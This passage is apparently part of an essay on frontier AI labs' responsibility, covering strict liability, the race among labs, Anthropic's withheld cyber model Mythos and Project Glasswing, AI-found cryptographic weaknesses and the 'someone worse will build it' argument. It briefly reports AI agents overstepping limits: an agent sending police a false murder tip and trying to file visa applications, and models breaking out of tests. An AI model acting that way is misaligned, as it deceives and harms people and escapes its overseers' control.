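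Ordinary negligence law would cover less of what the labs do. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explains that a court hearing a road accident case asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether a lab had followed the usual safety practices, but probably not whether it should have trained the model. Strict liability would make the lab account for the whole risk without forbidding the activity, just as people may blast with dynamite as long as they pay for the damage. Having to pay would distinguish the lab from a racketeer, who profits from the danger he creates.

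*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a platform on which most other activity will eventually run, and notes that American law largely protects the providers of such platforms from lawsuits over misuse. An electricity company, for example, is not liable for what burglars do with its power. This argument against holding labs responsible is reasonable where a customer misuses a model, but it has little force where a model escapes from the lab's own test.

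Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability gained support in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill out visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a compromise of strict but capped liability for only a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Weil opposes a cap because it would remove the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

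Even if liability were unlimited, victims could recover only what the company could pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. If there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in effect charge for harms 1,000 times as large as anyone could insure, but the remedy would be much weaker if there were only ten.

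Strict liability suits a lab that creates a danger and lets it out, but Weil acknowledges that it would not cover a lab that only hastens one. When Meta released its Llama 3.1 model for anyone to download in 2024, it plausibly helped other developers catch up, which could have pushed the leading labs to rush out new products. If one of those products then did harm, the victims could not plausibly sue Meta.

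### Viruses made to prepare for viruses

Virologists have already had this argument. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape or that a published method might help a terrorist.

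The researchers said they were revealing what nature could do and helping the world respond. To do this, they created new strains, and nobody knows whether nature would ever have produced them. If one had escaped, the researchers could therefore have been the cause of almost all the harm. Frontier labs have better evidence that others would have made their discoveries anyway, since competitors have repeatedly matched new abilities within months.

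In other respects the virologists had the stronger case. They meant to keep the virus locked up, not sell it, whereas a lab trains a model to sell access to it, and the skill that makes the model dangerous often also makes it valuable. The virologists also depended on public money. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of work for about a year from January 2012, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of the kind. It lifted that pause in December 2017 with a new review system. A government can pause research that depends on its grants much more easily than work at companies with their own investors.

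An AI lab's discoveries seem inevitable because other labs are competing to make them. Those labs watch one another closely, so when one speeds up, the others can too, whereas a virologist who works faster does not make new viruses evolve any faster in nature.

### How each lab answered another

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company founded in 2010. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes the message, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports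 that Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that colleagues recalled his fear that its head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to set up a dictatorship.

These emails are good evidence of how the founders talked to one another, but weaker evidence of why they acted. Altman was pitching a project to a man rich enough to fund it, and both sides in the lawsuit later had reasons to publish what suited them.

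In a November 2015 email that OpenAI published, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that might endanger humanity. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. This plan was more cautious than having no rule, but it meant that people worried about one company's power over humanity's future intended to give five people a similar power.

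Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google would not develop advanced AI first, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Google a reason to go faster. Within months, Google rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI research groups.

By then some of OpenAI's own staff had left to start a competitor. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, saying that they wanted a company more focused on safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause the training of more powerful models for six months. In July he announced xAI, which now belongs to his company SpaceX. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes his explanation that he had been dragging his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said that he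 preferred to be a participant rather than a spectator, and that it was now "pedal to the metal".

Each founder could point to a real danger that somebody else was creating. But Musk's "it" was mostly the work of other labs, and after he joined them, they could say the same about him. Similarly, when people at the front of a football crowd stand up, those behind them stand too, until everyone is standing although they would all rather sit and nobody outside the crowd is making them stand.

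Measuring each lab against what would happen without it can completely hide how much the labs together hasten the danger. Suppose, with invented dates, that three labs are racing, and that dangerous AI would arrive in 2028 if at least two labs raced but in 2040 if none did. If any one lab closed, the other two would still race and the date would still be 2028, so each lab can truthfully say that it has not hastened the danger. If all three closed, dangerous AI would arrive twelve years later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. A lab that accepts this argument cannot clear itself merely by showing that the others would have continued without it.

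### The latecomer's reply

A newer lab can answer that the race was already under way when it arrived, so it cannot be blamed for starting it. That is true of a company, and it should count somewhat in the lab's favor. Anthropic did not exist when OpenAI set out to beat Google, and it would be odd to blame Anthropic for decisions made in 2015.

The reply is less convincing for the people who run these companies. Amodei had helped lead the development of OpenAI's early language models, and Musk had co-founded OpenAI, so both had helped start the race that their companies joined late. They could say that they left OpenAI because they disliked what it had become, and leaving can be a good way to correct a mistake, but both then built competitors to it.

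Arriving late also does not excuse what someone does after arriving. A driver who joins a street race partway through did not start it, but he is responsible for his own speed and for making the others drive faster. In 1968 the Delaware Supreme Court held a driver liable for a crash even though his car had hit nobody, because he had been racing the driver who caused it. The comparison is unfair to the labs in one way, because no street racer joins to persuade the others to slow down, and Anthropic says that its example does something like this. If the evidence shows that it does, Anthropic has a better defence than being late.

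The excuse also weakens with time. In 2021 Anthropic was a small company responding to OpenAI and Google. Five years later its models are among the strongest in the world, and any new lab can make the same excuse by naming Anthropic as one of the powerful companies that somebody ought to challenge.

Two recent proposals would treat the labs as a group, so that none could cite the others as a reason to continue. One is a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in California in November 2026, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length and accepts them as correct, but objects that no other industry may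 treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. A single lab has some reason to call the danger inevitable, because it cannot stop its rivals. The five companies together have much less, because they make up much of the competition that each says it cannot stop. But no Chinese company is a defendant, so some of the race would continue even if the plaintiffs won completely.

Friedman proposes letting the labs carry on but making them pay for one another. If one lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest in proportion to how risky they were, judged by measures such as the computing power they use and their revenue from AI. Each would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them. A lab might take more risks if it expected others to pay, so Friedman would normally make it exhaust its own money first. A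 lab's share would not depend on whether it had started the race, so a company that joined last year with a very large model would owe more than a cautious one that had been there from the beginning.

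## A test case: AI that finds security flaws, and the defence offered against it

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview resembles a protection racket more closely than anything else the labs have done so far, because the company built a dangerous tool and then decided who would get protection from tools like it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was too good at finding and attacking software flaws for general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems before criminals had anything similar.

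### Who got the model and who chose them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the scheme it describes, lists eleven launch partners besides the company, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Besides the usage credits, worth up to $100 million, Anthropic committed $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. It priced the model at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a token being roughly a word.

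Anthropic chose the participants. It told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials on the model's abilities beforehand, which is different from asking their permission. Singh, who raised the problem of Google's head start in ProMarket, found the selection criteria unclear. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing, and the security company CrowdStrike got the model while its smaller competitors did not. Singh proposed that the partners ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether a planned collaboration would break antitrust law. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic, so asking for one need not have caused much delay.

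The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a broader complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They thought it sensible for Anthropic to start with the largest software makers, because AI models work best on the kind of widely used code that fills their training data. But hospitals, factories and regional banks run specialised software that Anthropic's engineers do not know well, and an attacker who knows that software could use a model like Mythos against it. Anthropic was making "unilateral decisions about which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first", they wrote, and people who never had a say would be harmed by its mistakes. They questioned the company's authority, though they believed it was trying to act responsibly.

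According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic widened access in June to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with the US government and others. Adding power, water and healthcare organisations answered part of Schneier and Lie's complaint. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

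In October, Anthropic stopped relying on hand-picked partners and invited security teams to apply for one of three levels of access, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. Anthropic still judges the applications. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave one of its models 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for a user with the lowest level of special access, and none for a user at the middle level.

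### Many flaws, few repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. In October, Anthropic reported, based on a survey of some partners, that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Outsiders cannot check that figure, because companies have good reason not to publish flaws before repairing them.

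The results for open-source software are easier to check, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of them. Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, has gone through it several times. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported his figures for November 2:

| Stage | Open-source findings |
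|---|---|
| Anthropic's total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left without duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The repair count is probably too low. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs while its ledger showed 202. But even double the count would be little more than 1% of the total.

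Mythos finds flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By October 8, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Some of the reports wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 45 reports and examined 34. Nineteen described no security flaw, and he confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Garrity found that the model's ratings also overstated severity. Among the flaws in the ledger that both the model and the maintainers had rated, Anthropic's model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

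*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, called the scheme a fantastic piece of public relations and criticised Anthropic for asking outsiders to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has since conceded part of the criticism. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" when it announced a larger security programme in October, with free scans for open-source projects.

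Companies that repair their own code have done better. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The protection has therefore gone mainly to organisations with enough staff to use it, some of which did not need Mythos.

### Whether small models could do the same

If cheap public models could find the same flaws, withholding Mythos kept little from criminals and gave its partners little advantage. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company with a rival system for finding flaws, describes a test of this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the faulty code behind two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and showed it to small, inexpensive models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in an operating system called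 FreeBSD, but only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in a similar system, OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentions a second study that reproduced much of Anthropic's analysis with small open models.

Fort's models had a much easier task than Mythos. He gave them the faulty passage of code, explained how the program used it and often added hints about what to consider, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the dispute, makes the same objection.

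A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw after the FreeBSD code had been repaired. Fort showed the repaired code to seven of the models, most of them three times. Only one recognised every time that the code was safe, and four never did. Those four reported a flaw in both the faulty and the repaired code, so their success on the faulty code proves very little.

Fort published these results and acknowledged the limits of his test. He did not deny that Mythos was very capable. He argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search beforehand and remove false alarms afterwards, so cheap models are good enough for much of the work in between. He told Axios, in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), that his company finds flaws this way at a fraction of the cost of relying on a frontier model alone.

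Unlike Fort and Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute has nothing to sell. It found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, a result Anthropic cites. So defenders can probably do a good deal with cheap tools, but Mythos was well ahead at carrying out attacks, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding it. Schneier later said it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but Fort's test can't support a claim that strong.

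### Old flaws and a new ability to exploit them

Anthropic revealed existing flaws, but it also built a tool that made them easier to exploit. Anyone who found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD could have used it, but a flaw does little harm while nobody can find it, and experts had missed this one for decades. According to Schneier and Lie, Mythos turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. Anthropic was responsible for that increase, even though Firefox's programmers were responsible for the flaws.

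Anthropic also created a store of secrets. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer on the day of the announcement, said that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Piper may have overstated how many projects were affected, but the backlog has since made the concern more serious. In November about 30,000 of Anthropic's open-source findings were still missing from the public ledger. Many may be false alarms, and Anthropic has shown no wish to use the rest, but a thief might. The people whose computers are at risk cannot find out which flaws the company knows about. Intelligence agencies keep such secrets too, but in principle they answer to elected governments.

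Garrity examined 300 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic or Glasswing by late September and found that attackers had exploited only two. That could be because most of the flaws were never very useful, or because Anthropic's precautions worked.

Criminals might still have got such models without Anthropic, though probably some months later. Within ten days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was also withholding a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, because of its hacking skills. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that models anyone can download would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that by late August the two labs and more than 100 other companies were warning organisations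 that they had only months to prepare. In September OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and at first let only trusted testers use its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Against that baseline, Anthropic brought the ability forward by months, not years. It also kept the model from most people during those months, so defenders may have gained more from the early start than attackers did. Anthropic's supporters can fairly say that a careless lab would have released such a model to everyone, but OpenAI, the next lab to build one, also held it back. The events of 2026 do not show whether OpenAI was following Anthropic's example or using its own judgment.

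### How far Glasswing is a racket

Project Glasswing clearly meets one of the four tests for a racket, because Anthropic charges for protection. It partly meets the other three, which are that the protector makes the danger, controls whether it appears, and leaves people no way out.

The charge is plainer here than in most of the labs' business, because a company that pays to scan its own code with Mythos is buying safety, while most chatbot customers are not. About three weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic also launched Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers. The free credits count in Anthropic's favour, although it values them at its own prices and they probably cost it less than $100 million to provide.

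Anthropic created part of the danger. It built a model that could find security flaws, but the flaws already existed and its competitors were building the same ability. Its control was strong but short-lived. In April it could decide whether anyone outside the company would ever use Mythos, but it could not stop OpenAI from producing something similar. Its control over its own models was also limited, because in June the US government ordered it to withdraw the most advanced ones temporarily.

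Organisations that pay for protection can switch to AISLE, to a public model or to their own engineers. Open-source maintainers are worse off. They did not ask anyone to build models that search their code for weaknesses, and if they ignore a genuine report, somebody else's model may find the same flaw. They deal with the new danger in unpaid hours. Unlike a racketeer, though, Anthropic gains nothing from the time they lose.

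Anthropic also threatens nobody, and it reports flaws to people who have never paid it, which someone running a protection racket would not do. Glasswing is therefore not extortion. But it is a paid defence against a danger that the seller helped create, which is reason enough for outsiders to check its price, its effectiveness and whom Anthropic chooses to protect.

### Weaknesses in encryption

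Later in 2026, the labs made discoveries about encryption that look even less like a racket. Encryption protects bank payments, passwords and private messages by scrambling data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Its security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" and were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US agency NIST issued to withstand future quantum computers.

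The companies were trying to calm people after a week of alarming and contradictory warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for the move to stronger encryption to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, plunged.

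The NSA had already tried to slow the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the agency had asked both labs weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also made progress, though less, and that it is unclear whether all the labs complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

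In this case the labs revealed the danger more than they created it. They also have no defence to sell, because the remedy is a set of public standards that anyone can adopt without paying an AI company. Changing systems is expensive, but the labs have to pay for it too, and both have brought forward the deadline for their own systems to the first half of 2027.

The labs still bear some blame, even though the weaknesses are old. A weakness in mathematics threatens nobody until someone finds it, and once a lab has written it down, a spy can steal it. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials fear that China could steal such findings.

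The labs publish some of this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described improved attacks on a simplified version of a widely used encryption method and on a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. Neither attack put any system in use at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (July 2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to acquire this skill, because the world was still moving to new standards and could gain confidence in the ones that survived. It is reasonable to withhold findings that put people at risk and publish the rest, but outside cryptographers then have to take the labs' word that the secret weaknesses pose no immediate threat.

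They could look to the NSA for a second opinion, but the NSA has its own interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that only it and a few American companies knew about. Its request for a pause may still be sincere, since it also has a great deal to lose if China learns of the weakness.

The day after the Times report, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported careful disclosure of dangerous discoveries but opposed slowing discovery itself. She argued that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption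 products, which may incline her towards more research, but many cryptographers with nothing to sell also believe that codes become trustworthy by surviving attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their statement the next day.

This is the replacement argument applied to mathematics, and it depends on how easily others could repeat the work. VandeHei reports that the labs have not broken today's encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Very few organisations have both that much computing power and models this good at mathematics. If all of them paused, others would probably still make the discovery eventually, but banks and hospitals might gain months to change their systems.

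## "If we don't build it, someone worse will": does building lower the risk?

Goldwasser's point that adversaries would make the same discoveries anyway is one case of the reasoning that frontier labs use to defend their whole business. The replacement argument runs:

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI whether or not this lab does.
2. The others would build it more dangerously.
3. If this lab builds it too, the total risk falls.
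4. Therefore this lab may build it.

If building lowers the risk, a separate moral argument is still needed to show that this makes building permissible. That question arises only if the three factual claims are true.

Anthropic makes the argument most openly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave, describes developing a potentially dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". It says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that he helped found Anthropic because he thought that, by building carefully and influencing others, it could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". His baseline is the world without Anthropic, so the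 argument depends on what that world would have been like.

### When another lab lowers the risk

A careful lab can lower the risk by building the dangerous system before a careless lab does, or by setting an example that makes the careless lab safer. It can also raise the risk by making everyone race faster. Building lowers the overall risk only if the reduction is larger than the increase.

Let w be the chance of catastrophe if a careless lab builds the system first, and c the lower chance if the careful lab does. The careful lab has a chance p of being first. If it loses, its example still lowers the winner's risk by s. Its entry adds a to the risk by speeding up the race. Without the careful lab, the risk is simply w. With it, the risk is

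pc + (1 − p)(w − s) + a.

Entry helps only if this is less than w, which means that

p(w − c) + (1 − p)s > a.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that w is 30%, c is 15%, p is one in three and s is 3 percentage points. The chance of winning is then worth 5 points (a third of 15) and the example is worth 2 (two thirds of 3). Entry lowers the risk only if it adds less than 7 points by speeding up the race. Changing one assumption at a time changes that limit:

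| Assumption changed | Entry helps only if a is below |
|---|---|
| None | 7 points |
| The lab's example has no effect (s = 0) | 5 points |
| The lab has a one-in-ten chance of being first | 4.2 points |
| The lab is only slightly more careful (c = 25%) | 3.7 points |
| There was one chance in five that nobody else would build the system | 1 point |

The last row assumes that dangerous AI is certain to be built if the lab enters, but only 80% likely to be built if it doesn't. The risk without the lab is then 24% instead of 30%, which removes nearly all the benefit of entering. A founder who is fairly sure that someone else will build dangerous AI may therefore still not be sure enough to justify entering.

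The inequality leaves out what happens after one lab gets there first. If a careless lab builds similar AI a year later, the careful lab has only postponed the danger, unless its own AI can protect people from the careless lab's. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. The quantities in the inequality also depend on one another. A lab that hurries to raise its chance of being first may become less careful and make its rivals hurry too.

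### Whether somebody else would build it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. People who dismissed concerns about safety ran several of them. But few organisations can pay for the computing power that frontier models need. The survey supports the claim that somebody would build dangerous AI eventually, but the labs need to show that somebody would build it almost as soon without them, because a delay of several years would give governments and safety researchers time to prepare.

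The heads of two labs have suggested they would stop if the others did. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought such an agreement very hard to enforce. If both men meant it, then when either argues that "someone else will build it," he is partly predicting what the other will do.

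In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and model the problem behind it. Two firms keep advancing a technology that could at any moment cause a disaster that wipes out both. A firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at some point. If they find out slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops alone loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices.

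Trust has a similar effect. In the model, disaster is certain if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, even when both would gladly have stopped together. At moderate levels of trust, either outcome is possible. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. The belief that somebody else will build dangerous AI can therefore be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

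Holden Karnofsky thinks this picture is wrong about the other labs. He joined Anthropic in 2025 after running Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and made his case that July in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He accepts that a decent person refrains from something, such as littering, if everyone would be better off refraining. But he thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He doesn't see competing with them as betraying a bargain, and compares it to shooting at tigers that are trying to kill you. If Anthropic left the race, he says, these developers would think that was "awesome" and hire the people who want to win. He expects that if everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the outcome would be worse.

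The interview discloses that Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who is a co-founder and the company's president. His logic is still sound, because restraint cannot be mutual if the other side doesn't want it. But his description of the other side has become less convincing since he gave it. Hassabis has spoken in favour of a joint pause, and OpenAI also says that it wants to pace development, as *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. These statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do, though, and all of them are still building.

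Critics of Anthropic reply that Karnofsky considers the engineers who would leave but overlooks the political effects. They say no large company has ever given up billions of dollars because it feared human extinction. If one did, officials who suspect marketing hype would have to reconsider, and employees of other labs might have to explain to their families why they were staying. The attention drawn by the resignation of a single researcher, Jacob Coxon, gives some idea of the possible effect. Amodei called for a slowdown within days, though the resignation may not have been the cause.

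A lab can close in protest only once. If governments did nothing in response, there would be one fewer company asking for regulation and just as many careless ones. But the critics' case has grown stronger as Anthropic has grown, because "they would carry on without us" is a weaker excuse for a leading lab than for a small one. Few people would have noticed if Anthropic had closed in 2021, but closing now would remove one of the strongest competitors and make news everywhere.

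The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a rough idea of how much one lab's restraint could lower the risk, leaving politics aside. His model has three equally careful labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating its own engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each lab devotes half its computing power to making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. The same limit on all three labs would lower the risk about four times as much. The 75% comes from a pessimistic scenario, and Gan presents his numbers as illustrations. But rivals in his model slow down somewhat when one lab does, even without sharing its fears, because their chances of winning have changed.

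### Whether the others are worse

A competitor may be worse because it is careless or because it would use AI to oppress people. Amodei has the second kind in mind when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a strong reason to care who controls a powerful system, but it matters much less if nobody can control it. A developer's good intentions do not keep a model from escaping, so for loss of control, the gap between w and c depends on engineering.

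Amodei thinks engineering can make a large difference to the risk. In his view, the chance of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong, so the chance isn't fixed. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that the same will hold for much more powerful ones.

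The evidence from 2026 does not show a wide safety gap between careful and careless labs. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had to report that their models had broken out of tests, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If nobody knows how to align one, careful and careless labs may fail almost equally often. The gap is probably wider for misuse, because a lab can choose to block a request for help with a weapon, while a company that releases its models for anyone to modify largely cannot.

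A lab must also compare itself with the competitor it would beat rather than the worst one it can imagine. A new American lab hires engineers and buys chips that would mostly have gone to other American labs. If the lab it overtakes would have carried an 18% risk instead of the 30% in the earlier example, being first would be worth only 1 point instead of 5. A reckless government may be far more dangerous, but that adds little to the case for a company whose success comes mainly at OpenAI's expense.

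Any lab can use the replacement argument, and the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all used some form of it against the labs that came before them. Each founder can treat their own company as c in the inequality and everyone else as w. Some of them must be wrong, because at most one of the three labs can be more careful than the other two.

The argument "if we don't build it, someone worse will" implies that one lab takes another's place, which seldom happens. When Anthropic entered the field, OpenAI and Google kept building. The labs are like three slightly drunk friends leaving a party, each convinced that the other two are worse drivers. If the friends share a car, their disagreement may get the best driver behind the wheel, but if each takes his own car, all three drive drunk.

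### What a careful lab's example achieves

Anthropic answers that it makes other labs behave better. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a lab influences its competitors through example and market pressure. He distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

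This testimony comes from the person who knows the most about Anthropic's recruiting, but who also has a strong stake in the conclusion. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so other companies may get a false impression of what attracts talent.

The public record gives some support to the claim that one lab's safety policy can lead others to adopt their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the testing group now called METR had already been promoting such policies, and the British government had asked the labs for theirs before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic's move as the first large lab to publish a policy probably influenced the others, but it was not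 the only influence.

More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Amodei notes that the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to provide an independent external auditor or evaluator but sets no penalty for failing to do so. An auditor may see much less than an employee does, so the practice seems to have spread in a weaker form.

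Karnofsky thinks a lab should develop safety measures so cheap that competitors have little reason to refuse them. He takes the idea from farm animal welfare campaigns, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and restaurant chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly, because refusing meant bad publicity and agreeing cost little. Karnofsky estimates adherence to the pledges at about half, perhaps more, and considers the campaigns Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

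The comparison also shows the limits of the method. A filter that stops people from tricking a model into helping with a weapon is like a cage-free egg, since it costs a little more and customers barely notice. Waiting six months to train the next model is more like giving up eggs. If preventing loss of control requires that kind of sacrifice, a careful lab's example will do the least about the danger that Amodei now puts first. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, and says one must be content with improving the situation even if it doesn't become good.

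Harder racing may also offset some of the improvement. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing becomes less dangerous, so the labs race harder. They raise the share devoted to capability from 50% to 75%, leaving less for their customers, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. If the labs also had a common speed limit, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to about 4%.

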